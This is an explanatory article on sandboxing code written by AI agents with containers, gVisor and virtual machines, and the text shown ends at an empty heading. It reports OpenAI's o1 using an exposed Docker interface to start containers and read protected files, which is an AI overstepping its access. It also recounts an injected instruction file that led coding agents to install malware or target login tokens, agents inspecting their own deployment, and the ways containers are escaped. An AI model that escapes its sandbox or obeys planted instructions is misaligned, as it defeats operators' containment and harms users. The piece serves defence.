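# Running untrusted AI-generated code in virtual machines and containers: isolation techniques and their limits

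## What is being isolated, and from what

A sandbox is an environment that restricts a program's access to the computer it runs on. Cloud companies have long used sandboxes to run many customers' programs on the same machine, and web browsers use them for the code in web pages. Sandboxes are now also used to run code written by AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, and a coding agent's main tool is usually a command line. The model writes a command or a program, the agent's software runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. Much of this code runs before anyone has read it. Many agents ask a person to approve each action, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that users get used to the requests and approve risky ones without looking.

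Operators therefore run the code in a container, behind a user-space kernel or inside a virtual machine. All three limit what the code can do to the host, meaning the machine and operating system that run the sandbox. A sandbox includes both the isolation technique and the files and network connections that the operator gives the code, and many of the problems start with those files and connections.

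### Why an agent's code counts as untrusted

Security engineers call code untrusted when nobody can vouch for what it will do, whether or not anyone suspects malice. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, treats agents as a whole as untrusted. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes between shell commands that the model generates, third-party scripts that the agent fetches while it works, and tool plugins of unknown origin. Some of the code an agent runs therefore doesn't come from the model.

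The most ordinary danger is that the code is wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests agents' capabilities in sandboxes, said in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) that its main concern was accidental damage to infrastructure. A mistake can also let an attacker in. Language models sometimes invent a software package name, and if someone has published malware under that name, the agent installs it.

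Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. NVIDIA ranks it as the primary threat to coding agents, since an attacker can hide such text in a code repository, a proposed change or the instruction files that agents look for in a project folder. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one such file, which the firm Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file looked like dull engineering guidelines but directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious package. In the firm's own tests, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. The firm also wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code that targeted the user's login token, and it worked about half the time. Forever's software blocks attacks of this kind, so the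 firm has an interest in the result, and most of its runs used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The method worked readily in these tests, but they did not measure how common such attacks are.

A model can also reach systems it was not meant to reach without an attacker being involved. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's documentation of its o1 model. During a hacking exercise, the model scanned the network and found an open control interface for Docker, the widely used container software, on the test machine. It used the interface to start its own containers and read protected files. Marchand and colleagues point out that an agent's awareness of its environment helps make it capable, but also makes escape possible when its goals or instructions go wrong.

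A sandbox has to hold in all of these cases, against an opponent who can already run code inside it. Someone attacking a web server must first find a flaw that lets them run code there, but an agent's code execution is "granted by design", as Marchand and colleagues write. They therefore test for escape, which means gaining access to the host or another sandbox that the isolation should have denied. Anyone running an agent also has to consider what the code can reach without escaping, because it can do plenty of harm from inside the sandbox.

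Inspecting the agent's commands is not enough either. NVIDIA notes that the agent's software can check a command before it starts but cannot monitor or control what the resulting program does, and that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. The limits therefore have to be enforced in a layer beneath the program.

### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the privileged core of an operating system. It controls memory, files, devices and the network, which ordinary programs cannot access directly. To use them, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or send a packet. The kernel checks the request and carries it out with its own full privileges. This keeps programs apart, but it also gives hostile code a way to attack the kernel. A crafted or oddly timed system call can trigger a kernel bug,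 which can give the attacker control of the whole machine. The *Security Model* of gVisor, a sandboxing tool, describes bugs of this sort as the most common form of exploit.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of a kernel that they share with the host. A program inside may have access to only a few files and no view of processes outside the container, but it still uses the host's kernel. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program, running without kernel privileges, that handles a sandbox's system calls in place of the host kernel. The main example is gVisor, developed at Google.

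A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. That operating system and its programs are called the guest. Two pieces of host software run the guest, the hypervisor and the virtual machine monitor (VMM), though many texts use the two names interchangeably. The hypervisor is the privileged part, and it runs the virtual machine using features that Intel and AMD began building into their processors in 2005. In Linux the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host kernel. The VMM is a host program that sets up the virtual machine and emulates its devices, such as a disk and a network card. QEMU, a long-established VMM, can emulate a great deal of hardware. Amazon built a much simpler VMM, Firecracker, which emulates a disk, a network card and a serial console but has no USB, sound or video (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020). A microVM is a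 virtual machine with this few emulated devices, built to start fast and use little memory.

### A package nobody has read

A coding agent working on a web application needs a library, so it installs a package with npm, the usual installer for JavaScript code. Nobody has read the package's install script, a small program that prepares the package for use. The script opens a file and sends a network packet, as many legitimate install scripts do.

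For years npm automatically ran install scripts from every package in the dependency chain, as well as from the one the developer had named (Rojas, *Typing one install command has run strangers' code on developer machines*, 2026). Since version 12, which GitHub released in July 2026, npm runs a dependency's install script only if the project explicitly allows it (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). This is an improvement, but unread code can still run. The approvals are stored in a file inside the project (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026), and an agent with a command line and write access to the project can usually add one itself. Malicious code in the body of a package also still runs once a program loads it (Rojas, 2026).

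Agents install too many packages for people to realistically read all the code. The firm Bloom Security estimates, from data on dozens of organisations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's (cited in Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). Those counts leave out dependencies, and usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer before the install.

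In a container, both of the script's requests go straight to the host kernel, which carries them out with its own file and network code, within the limits set for the container. Under gVisor, a component called the Sentry intercepts both requests and handles them with its own file and network code. When the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes a separate, restricted request. It gets access to the file through a helper process called the Gofer, and it writes the finished packet to a virtual network device. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles both requests with its ordinary disk and network drivers. The hardware those drivers control is emulated, so when the guest kernel uses it, the processor typically suspends the guest and gives control to KVM. KVM then passes the work to the VMM, which reads from a file on the host or gives the packet to the host's network code.

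The host kernel may well do some of the work whether a script runs in a container, under gVisor or in a virtual machine, but who composes the kernel's requests differs. A script in a container chooses the exact arguments of the system call. Under gVisor or in a virtual machine, reading a file can still end in a read by the host kernel, but the Sentry or the VMM makes that call, and the script cannot pass its own arguments to the host kernel. gVisor's developers call this the difference between direct and indirect interaction with the host, and most of the security that gVisor and virtual machines offer over a container comes from it.

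### Four things to protect

If the operator has allowed access to the file and the destination, the script's requests succeed in all three arrangements. Whether that is harmless depends on what the operator needs to protect: the host, other tenants, outside systems, or the data and credentials inside the sandbox.

A tenant is a user or workload that shares a physical machine with others it should not be able to affect. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues describe two threat models in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM*. In the first, a malicious user attacks host software such as KVM or the VMM. In the second, the user attacks another tenant's sandbox while their programs take turns on a processor core or run at the same time on shared hardware. Isolation technology exists mainly to prevent these two kinds of attack. Amazon built Firecracker so that different customers' programs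 could share hardware safely, and gVisor's developers built it to keep untrusted programs away from bugs in the host kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on securing agents on the cluster software Kubernetes, recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, because a sandbox reused across users can carry contamination from one user to the next.

Isolation does much less to protect outside systems. A virtual machine with an open network connection transmits an attack on someone else's server just as it transmits a download, because the VMM handles both as packets. Restricting where packets may go requires a separate control. NVIDIA lists limits on egress, the traffic leaving a sandbox, as a mandatory control of its own, and AISI's sandboxing protocol grades host isolation and network isolation separately, with another scale for the tools a model may use.

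The contents of the sandbox are the hardest to protect, because the code needs some of them to do its job. Project folders often hold access keys for other services. If the install script reads a file of keys and sends them out over the network, the attacker gets them without the code ever escaping the sandbox. Cutting off the network prevents this, but an agent can still learn a lot. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only outside connection was to language models, through internal proxies, and prompted it to find out what it could about its deployment. The agent identified AISI by name, partly from domain names in network settings and certificates. It also worked out the operator's full name and part of the institute's cloud infrastructure.

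None of this helps with code that runs outside the sandbox. On 8 October 2026 researchers found a malicious release of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs agents and their code in isolated environments. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), explains that the package's install script ran on the developer's own machine or build server, before any sandbox was involved, and tried to steal credentials there. The attackers therefore did not need to break Tensorlake's isolation. In the running example, it matters a great deal that the agent runs the install script inside the sandbox too.

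### Attack surface and consequence

Attack surface is the code outside the sandbox that processes input from inside it. The more of that code there is, and the more privileged it is, the more chances an attacker has to find a usable bug. According to Agache and colleagues, as of 2020 QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code, KVM had another 120,000, and Firecracker, which replaces QEMU but still relies on KVM, had about 50,000. For containers, the relevant code is the host kernel. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu Linux installation of 2015 needed 224 different system calls to run without problems, so an operator cannot block access to much of the kernel without breaking programs.

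Line counts are a rough guide to risk at best. Agache and colleagues also cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which suggests that rarely used features carry most of the risk. gVisor's developers add that device emulation inside the host kernel can be more complex than a simple system call, so a virtual machine is not automatically safer. An operator who leaves a control interface open to a container also adds that interface to the attack surface, and Marchand and colleagues found that leading models already exploit such errors reliably.

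The consequence of an attack is what the attacker controls after it succeeds. Suppose the install script exploits a bug in the kernel that handles its system calls. In a container, that kernel is the host's, so the attacker can take over the host and every other container on it. In a virtual machine, the same bug gives the attacker control of the guest, and going further requires a second flaw, in KVM or the VMM. Under gVisor, the script would have to exploit a bug in the Sentry, and the attacker would then control an ordinary process under tight restrictions.

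A script can also do harm without exploiting any vulnerability, for example by reading a cloud access key from the project folder and sending it to an attacker. The attacker then has whatever the key gives access to, regardless of which isolation technique was used. gVisor's developers acknowledge that someone who takes over a program in its sandbox keeps access to everything the sandbox is allowed to reach. Running code that nobody has read in a microVM that contains a company's production keys can therefore be riskier than running it in a plain container on a spare machine with no keys and no network.

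## Containers: how they confine a program and how the confinement fails

A Linux container combines several kernel features. VMware's documentation lists namespaces, control groups and security modules. Docker and similar software also restrict capabilities, which are the separate powers of the root user, and filter system calls with a kernel feature called seccomp. The host kernel enforces all of these restrictions and also carries out the confined program's system calls.

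### The parts of a container

Namespaces limit what a process can see. A process in its own mount namespace has its own tree of files. In its own process namespace, it can list and signal only the processes in the container, and in its own network namespace, it has separate network interfaces, addresses and routes. Some parts of Linux have no namespace. Docker's documentation lists two examples, the system time and the kernel's keyring, which stores passwords and encryption keys. A container that could set the clock would change it for the whole host, so Docker blocks the system calls that set it.

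Control groups limit how much processor time and memory a group of processes can use, and how many processes it can contain. The kernel tracks this use and, when the group reaches a limit, slows it down, refuses new requests or kills a process. This protects the host and its other tenants from a script that uses too many resources, whether by accident or on purpose.

Traditionally, the root user on Linux passes every permission check. Capabilities split that power into about forty pieces, such as the power to load code into the kernel, set the clock or restart the machine. Docker gives the root user in a container only a small subset of these, enough to install packages and change file ownership but not to restart the host.

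Seccomp filters system calls. Docker's default profile is an allowlist, and a program that makes a call outside it gets a "permission denied" error. The profile blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, and Docker calls it "moderately protective". Many of the blocked calls also require a capability that the container lacks, so they stay blocked even if there is a mistake in one of the two restrictions. Docker also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for input and output, because attackers could use its vulnerabilities to break out of containers.

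A security module adds further rules inside the kernel. The two common ones are AppArmor, which Ubuntu and Debian use, and SELinux, which Red Hat's systems use. SELinux labels processes and files, and a process with a container's label can open only files whose labels permit it, even if the process has reached the host's file tree. The kernel checks the module's rules when it is about to open a file or create a network connection, whichever system call requested the action. Seccomp acts earlier, when the system call arrives.

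### User namespaces and rootless containers

Root inside an ordinary Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host. The container's other restrictions limit what it can do, but a process that gets past them is root on the whole machine. A user namespace translates user IDs so that root inside the container is an unprivileged user outside it. Docker, as quoted by the firm iVision, advises running a container's program as a non-root user and using this translation for programs that have to run as root. LXC, an older container system, prioritizes user namespaces.

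In a rootless container, the software that starts the container runs as an ordinary user. That user creates a user namespace and builds the container inside it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the container software then gets an ordinary account on the host, which gives much less control than root.

The drawback of user namespaces is that they let ordinary users reach more of the kernel. A process has every capability over the things it creates in its own user namespace. It can create a network namespace there and configure that namespace's interfaces, firewall rules and encrypted tunnels. Before user namespaces existed, only root could reach most of the kernel code for these jobs.

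Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes an escape disclosed in July 2026. When splitting large packets under IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, the kernel miscalculated a length and wrote past the end of a buffer. A user inside a container could use that error to control kernel memory, get around SELinux and become root on the host. The user had to be able to create network namespaces, which Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 lets ordinary users do through user namespaces. Red Hat has released fixed kernels. For machines that could not be updated at once, it suggested turning off unprivileged user namespaces, but warned that this breaks rootless containers and some application sandboxes.

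Docker's default seccomp profile prevents a program in a container from creating new namespaces. The kernel requires a capability to create most kinds of namespace but not user namespaces, so dropping capabilities would not block user namespaces, but the seccomp filter does. Based on Red Hat's description of the IPv6 flaw, the filter should block that way of exploiting it. A host that runs rootless containers must still allow user namespaces for the accounts that start them.

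### What happens to the install script's two requests

Suppose the npm install script from the previous section, which opens a file and sends a packet, runs in a container with Docker's default settings. When the script tries to open the file, the kernel first applies the seccomp filter, which allows the call because almost every program opens files. The kernel then looks up the path in the container's mount namespace, so /etc/passwd leads to the container's password file rather than the host's. Next, it checks the script's user ID against the file's permissions and applies the security module's rules. If nothing forbids access, the script can read the file.

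Those contents usually come from the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory. The host has only one page cache, and containers that start from the same image (the packaged files a container is built from) can read the same cached copy of a file.

To send the packet, the script requests a socket, the kernel's object for a network connection. The seccomp filter checks the socket's type, and the security module can check again as the kernel creates the socket. The host kernel's network code then assembles the packet and sends it through the container's virtual network interface. The other end of that virtual link is on the host, whose firewall rules determine whether the packet leaves the machine.

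### A hardened configuration, setting by setting

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* and the consultancy Xebia recommend nearly the same settings for a hardened container. These settings all tighten the parts described above.

Running an install script as a non-root user prevents it from changing the container's system files and blocks escapes that start from root inside the container. If the script reaches the host's files, it has only an ordinary user's rights there. Coding agents often try to install system packages as root, so the operator has to put those packages in the image beforehand.

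Dropping all capabilities then removes those that Docker would otherwise leave to root. A non-root process usually has no active capabilities anyway, so this mainly matters if a process later becomes root. The "no new privileges" setting makes that harder. Some Linux programs are marked as setuid, so they run with their owner's rights, usually root's, no matter who starts them. With the setting on, the kernel ignores this mark, and the script cannot become root by starting such a program.

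A read-only root filesystem stops the script from replacing programs in the container or leaving something behind for the next task to run. The agent still needs somewhere to work, so the operator adds a writable directory. In Xebia's example, this is a temporary 64-megabyte directory from which the kernel will not start programs. That restriction does not stop an agent from running scripts stored there, because Node.js or Python can still read a script from the directory and run it.

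Docker's default seccomp profile blocks the riskier system calls. Docker recommends against changing it, but operators sometimes turn it off to get a program working.

Limits on processes, memory and processor time stop a script from using up the host's resources by starting copies of itself. Xebia allows 100 processes, 256 megabytes of memory and one processor core. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* allows a gigabyte of memory, which is more realistic for building a web application. That paper also pins the image to a cryptographic fingerprint, so nobody can substitute a different one, and withholds the token that Kubernetes otherwise gives programs to communicate with the cluster.

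These settings shrink the attack surface, but the host kernel remains part of it. The script can still open files, create sockets and start processes, because it needs to do these things to be useful.

### Misconfiguration

An attacker can often escape a container without exploiting a bug, because the operator has given the container too much access to the host. The clearest example is privileged mode, which people use to give a container access to hardware or to run Docker inside it. Privileged mode grants every capability and access to the host's devices, and turns off the seccomp filter and the usual AppArmor rules. Root in a privileged container therefore has almost as much power over the host as the host's own root user.

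Exposing the container-control socket has much the same effect. Docker's background service normally runs as root and accepts commands through this socket. Operators share it with a container so that a program inside, such as a coding agent, can build and start other containers, but the program can then also request a privileged one. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that processes with access to the socket can in effect take full control of the host. OpenAI's o1 model found this kind of interface open on the network during its hacking exercise.

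Writable host directories are harder to avoid. If a container can write to a directory from which the host loads programs or settings, code in the container can plant commands there that the host later runs. An agent's project folder is usually a host directory too, and it may contain configuration files with commands that the developer's tools run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's mandatory controls therefore include blocking writes to such files, wherever they are. They also include blocking writes outside the project folder.

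Each of these cases depends on a decision by the operator, and the fix is to reverse it. On a large system, it helps to have the platform refuse such settings. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends that agents and their sandboxes run under the restricted Pod Security Standard, a set of Kubernetes rules that prohibits privileged containers and containers that share the host's namespaces or mount host directories.

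Misconfigurations deserve attention before more exotic flaws because they take little skill to exploit. Marchand and colleagues built test containers with known weaknesses. The easy ones included privileged mode, writable host directories and an exposed Docker service. They estimated that a security professional would need less than 30 minutes to escape a container at that level of difficulty. AI models can also carry out many of these escapes, as a later section describes.

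### Flaws in the container runtime

The runtime sets up the namespaces, control groups and other restrictions, then starts the confined program. The most common runtime is runc, which Docker and many Kubernetes systems use. In an ordinary installation, runc starts as root on the host and has to enter the container while it works. An attacker who controls the container's contents may be able to manipulate runc as it enters.

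The runc maintainers disclosed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2019-5736, in February 2019. A process running as root in a container could overwrite the host's copy of runc, and the host would run the attacker's code as root the next time it used runc. The attacker had to either supply the image for a new container or control a container that someone then entered to run a command. The fix made runc run from a protected copy of itself. A user namespace also blocked the attack if it did not map the container's root to the host's root.

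CVE-2024-21626, a runc flaw disclosed in January 2024, could let a program in a container reach the host's files. While starting a container, runc left open a reference to a directory on the host, which the program could use to access them. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to influence the image or the directory in which a program started. Version 1.1.12 of runc fixed it.

In November 2025 runc's maintainers disclosed three related flaws, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881, involving the special files through which Linux exposes kernel settings. Normally runc hides the dangerous ones or makes them read-only. An attacker who swapped files while runc was preparing a container could make it leave such a file exposed or write to the wrong one. The attacker needed some control over how the container's files were mounted, which a malicious image or build file could provide. Versions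 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 fix the flaws, and user namespaces again block the most serious forms of the attack.

To exploit any of the five flaws, an attacker has to get runc to start or enter a container whose contents the attacker influences. A web service may start its container once and leave it running for weeks, but an agent's software often enters the container anew for each command. In the setup of Marchand and colleagues, for example, the model's commands reach the container through Docker's function for running a program in an existing container. Each command therefore makes runc enter an environment that earlier commands may have altered, so updating runc promptly is more important for agents than for most other uses. Add-ons to the runtime, including NVIDIA's toolkit for giving containers access to GPUs, can have flaws of the same kind.

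### Flaws in the shared kernel

A kernel flaw can be worse for the operator because it can defeat even a properly configured container with an up-to-date runtime. Several of the best-known flaws let a process change the page cache copy of a file it only has permission to read.

In March 2022, Max Kellermann disclosed Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for pipes, which pass data between programs. The kernel failed to clear an old marker on a piece of memory, so it could treat a page of a read-only file as a buffer that a program was allowed to write to. Any user who could run code on kernel 5.8 or later could exploit the flaw until kernel updates fixed it.

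Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) followed, becoming public on 29 April 2026. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it with the help of an AI-based code analysis tool. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the error is in a module that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption code. An unprivileged user can reliably change four bytes of their choice in the page cache copy of any file they can read, without depending on lucky timing. The kernel does not mark the page as changed, so it never writes the change to disk, and a tool that checks the file on disk does not detect it.

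CERT/CC gives kernel 4.17 as the first version affected by the flaw, while the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) gives 4.14. Both date the flaw to 2017, so it had been in Linux for most of a decade.

According to Docker (2026), an attacker exploiting Copy Fail from a container needed to run code there and create a socket connected to the kernel's encryption code. Docker's default settings allowed this, and the attack required no special capability. The attacker could become root in the container by altering the in-memory copy of a setuid program. Because containers share the host's page cache, the host and every other container using the same file also used the altered version.

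The hardened configuration would have only partly protected against Copy Fail. "No new privileges" should block the step in which a setuid program makes the attacker root. It does not prevent the change to the page cache, and neither does a read-only filesystem, because the attacker never writes to the file in the normal way. If the altered file belongs to a program that another container runs as root, the damage happens in that container.

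The real fix was a kernel update that undid the 2017 change, so that the encryption code again put its results in separate memory. But the exploit became public before many Linux distributions had an update ready. UCLA (2026) cited reports of attacks on 30 April, one day after the disclosure, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned on 1 May that a working exploit was circulating and that cloud and Kubernetes systems were at risk. On 27 May, Docker said Ubuntu still had no kernel patch.

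Docker tried to close the gap in version 29.4.2, which made its default seccomp filter reject the dangerous socket type. But Linux also has an older system call for creating sockets, which passes the kernel only the memory address of its arguments. A seccomp filter can read the address but not the arguments stored there, so it cannot distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one. Docker therefore blocked the older call altogether, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including older games. Limiting the block to 32-bit containers was no solution because 64-bit programs can also use the older call.

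In version 29.4.3 Docker lifted that block and moved the rule to AppArmor and SELinux. The security module checks when the kernel creates the socket, so the rule applies whichever call the program used. On a host with neither module active, an attacker can still use the older call until the operator updates the kernel. Docker's documentation of the default profile still lists that call as denied.

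Dirty Frag became public on 7 May, a week after Copy Fail. It combined two flaws in the kernel's network code, one in IPsec traffic encryption (CVE-2026-43284) and one in RxRPC (CVE-2026-43500), a protocol used by a distributed file system. Both let an attacker write to the page cache. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* places Dirty Frag in the same class as Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail, and notes that it works even where the administrator has disabled the module behind Copy Fail.

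This disclosure also came before the patch. The Record reported that someone had broken the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy in which developers prepare a fix, and that the researcher who found the flaws published his account after consulting the Linux maintainers. According to that account, a reliable attack needed both flaws. In *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, Stanescu (2026) more cautiously advised Ubuntu users to disable the modules for both, since either flaw could still be exploited alone. Stanescu also wrote that Dirty Frag might allow an escape from a container, though nobody had yet published an exploit for this.

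Unlike the IPsec flaw, the RxRPC flaw requires no new namespaces. For the IPsec flaw, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) suggests turning off unprivileged user namespaces, the same stopgap as for the IPv6 escape. This also works against Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), a third flaw that Red Hat groups with Dirty Frag. Administrators who do not use IPsec can block its modules instead. Kernel updates now fix all of these flaws on the affected Red Hat systems, and Ubuntu has fixed the original two.

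DirtyClone, which the firm JFrog described in June, affects the same components as Dirty Frag, and Ubuntu notes that blocking those modules protects against it too. Ubuntu's security team also dealt with PinTheft in May and pedit COW in June. Counting the IPv6 escape, there were at least six public disclosures of kernel flaws that let an ordinary user become root between 29 April and 1 July 2026. Not all of these flaws have been shown to allow escape from a container, but operators who relied on containers that spring had to update host kernels repeatedly, sometimes after the exploit was already public. Ubuntu can install such updates automatically within a day, but the host stays vulnerable until it restarts, and a restart interrupts every container on it.

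### When a container is enough

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends "robust sandboxes" for higher-risk uses, with access only to what the task requires. The advice also warns that agents may discover configuration weaknesses or vulnerabilities in the controls around them and escape. The reported advice does not rank containers against virtual machines, but both kinds of flaw are common in containers.

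*Containing the Autonomous Operator* argues that generated code needs stronger isolation than a standard container, because one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Xebia calls it a mistake to treat a container as a hard security boundary. The events of 2026 support this view when the code may be hostile and the host has other tenants. Once an exploit as small and reliable as Copy Fail's is public, an attacker needs little skill to include it in a malicious package, whose install script can then run it.

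People who say that a container is not a security boundary usually mean that it is weaker than a virtual machine. A hardened container is still a considerable obstacle to code that carries no kernel exploit, and most of an agent's mistakes involve no such exploit. For example, a script that deletes the wrong directory or uses up the memory will do its damage inside the container. Much of the open-source software for agents relies on standard Docker containers, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to performance and compatibility.

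NVIDIA's security team recommends a virtual machine to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's, but does not make this mandatory. Its mandatory controls limit network access and file writes, and an operator can apply them to a container. These priorities are reasonable for a company whose agents work on its own code, on machines that it patches quickly and shares with no one else. Such code is semi-trusted. It may contain errors or the occasional malicious package, but an outsider cannot simply submit a program to run.

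Containers are also useful inside a virtual machine, where they keep tasks apart and limit their resources while the virtual machine limits how far a kernel exploit can spread. CERT/CC notes that Copy Fail works against the kernel inside a virtual machine but cannot be used directly to reach the host. For their escape tests, Marchand and colleagues ran each container inside a virtual machine so that a model that broke out would still be confined.

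How much an outer virtual machine helps depends on who shares it. If a cloud service gives each customer a virtual machine and runs that customer's tasks in containers inside it, an exploit like Copy Fail exposes only that customer's other tasks. If the service puts several customers' containers in one virtual machine, those customers share a kernel, and one whose install script carries the exploit can reach the others' code and keys.

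## User-space kernels: answering system calls outside the host kernel

gVisor gives each sandbox a kernel of its own, which runs on the host as an ordinary program. An exploit for the host kernel then has no direct target, even when many customers share the machine. To use gVisor, an operator installs its runtime, runsc, alongside or in place of runc, and Docker or Kubernetes can start the same container images with it.

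### How the Sentry answers a system call

Google's engineers wrote gVisor's kernel, the Sentry, from scratch in Go. It has its own code for files, memory, processes, signals and networking, and it never passes a program's system calls through to the host. Sandboxed programs cannot use a kernel feature that the Sentry lacks, even if the host supports it.

gVisor's developers give the example of a program that asks for its own process number. The Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it, without making any request to the host kernel. The sandbox's processes do not appear in the host's process list either. Other calls need some help from the host. When one program in the sandbox waits for data from another, the Sentry may ask the host kernel to make a thread wait.

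gVisor does not hide itself from the code it confines. A program that reads the kernel log gets a set of invented messages, beginning with "Starting gVisor..." and continuing with jokes, so an agent that explores its surroundings can easily find out what it is running on.

### Systrap and KVM

gVisor has to intercept a system call before the host kernel carries it out. It has two ways of doing this, which its developers call platforms.

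The default platform, Systrap, uses seccomp, the same kernel feature that Docker uses to block dangerous calls. Systrap uses it to make the host kernel interrupt the program instead of carrying out its call. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) explains that the kernel sends the program a signal, and a small handler that gVisor has placed in the program's process catches it. The handler copies the request into memory that it shares with the Sentry, and the Sentry carries out the call. Hostile code in the same process may be able to write to that memory too, so the Sentry has to treat its contents as untrusted.

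On Intel and AMD processors, Systrap can often skip both the filter and the signal. Many programs make a system call with two adjacent instructions totaling seven bytes. After gVisor catches such a pair once, it can replace the pair with a jump of the same length to code that contacts the Sentry directly. Avoiding the jump doesn't help a hostile program, because the filter still catches any ordinary system call.

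The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization features. The sandboxed program runs at the least privileged level of a virtual machine, and the Sentry acts as both the guest's operating system and the VMM. Unlike an ordinary virtual machine, this one has no emulated disk or network card.

Systrap needs no virtualization support and runs on most Linux machines, including ordinary cloud virtual machines. The KVM platform needs a suitable processor, KVM on the host and permission to use it. Inside a cloud virtual machine, it also needs nested virtualization, which runs one virtual machine inside another. gVisor's *Changing Platforms* advises against nested virtualization in production because it performs poorly and has a history of security flaws. gVisor's *Platform Guide* therefore recommends KVM on physical machines and Systrap inside virtual ones.

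An administrator can switch platforms without changing anything in the sandbox, but the switch changes which host code the isolation depends on. Systrap relies on the host's seccomp and signal code, while the KVM platform relies on KVM, which has had serious flaws.

### The install script under gVisor

When the npm install script tries to open a file in the project folder, Systrap catches the call and the Sentry looks up the path in its own file tree. The Sentry can handle some files by itself, such as those in /proc, where Linux presents information about processes and kernel settings. A project file is on the host, so the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, a separate process with slightly more privileges. The Gofer opens the file and returns a file descriptor, a handle for the open file. The Sentry reads the file through that handle with an ordinary host system call. In a mode called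 directfs, the Sentry is also allowed to open host files itself.

The host's file system code still handles file names and data from the sandbox. If the operator makes a host directory writable, sandboxed code can write to it under gVisor, with the same risks as in a container.

To send its packet, the script asks for a socket, which the Sentry creates in its own network stack. Go code in the Sentry splits the data into packets, adds the addresses and tracks the connection. The Sentry writes each packet to a virtual network device, where the host kernel applies its firewall rules and forwards it. The host code that examines and routes packets still processes bytes that the script has influenced, but the script never gets a host socket to configure. If an operator turns on host networking, the Sentry can create real host sockets, which exposes much more of the host's network code.

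gVisor does not decide which destinations are acceptable. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. It uses gVisor to isolate the agents from the host kernel, and separate layers to keep access keys out of their containers and restrict their network destinations.

### What an attacker has to get through

Most exploits written for the Linux kernel fail under gVisor because they can't reach the vulnerable code. CVE-2020-14386 was a memory corruption flaw in a Linux feature for capturing network packets. Exploiting it required a capability that Docker grants by default so that tools such as ping work. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that the Sentry does not implement the part of the feature that the exploit needs.

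An attacker who wants to reach the host through system calls must first exploit a bug in the Sentry. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs such as Linux. Go allows "unsafe" code that bypasses those protections, so gVisor's developers keep such code in specially named files where reviewers can find it. They also ban C code from the Sentry and continuously test the Sentry with malformed input.

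An attacker who takes over the user-space kernel controls an ordinary host process that runs as the user "nobody", with no capabilities and empty namespaces. A seccomp filter limits the process to a short list of host calls, including calls to read and write files that are already open, set timers, handle signals and synchronise threads. In the usual configuration, it cannot start another program on the host or open a network connection there. To take over the host, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the host kernel code that handles one of the permitted calls.

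One example is GhostLock, a Linux flaw in the code that manages threads waiting for locks. The Sentry uses the same family of system calls when it needs a thread to wait. gVisor's developers class GhostLock as defended in their security record for 2026 because a program in the sandbox cannot call that code directly. Whether an attacker who already controls the Sentry could exploit the flaw would depend on which variants of the call the filter allows.

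gVisor's developers say that breaking out requires exploiting both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. That holds for attacks through system calls, but an attacker might also target the processor, the Gofer or the software that sets up the sandbox.

### gVisor's vulnerability record

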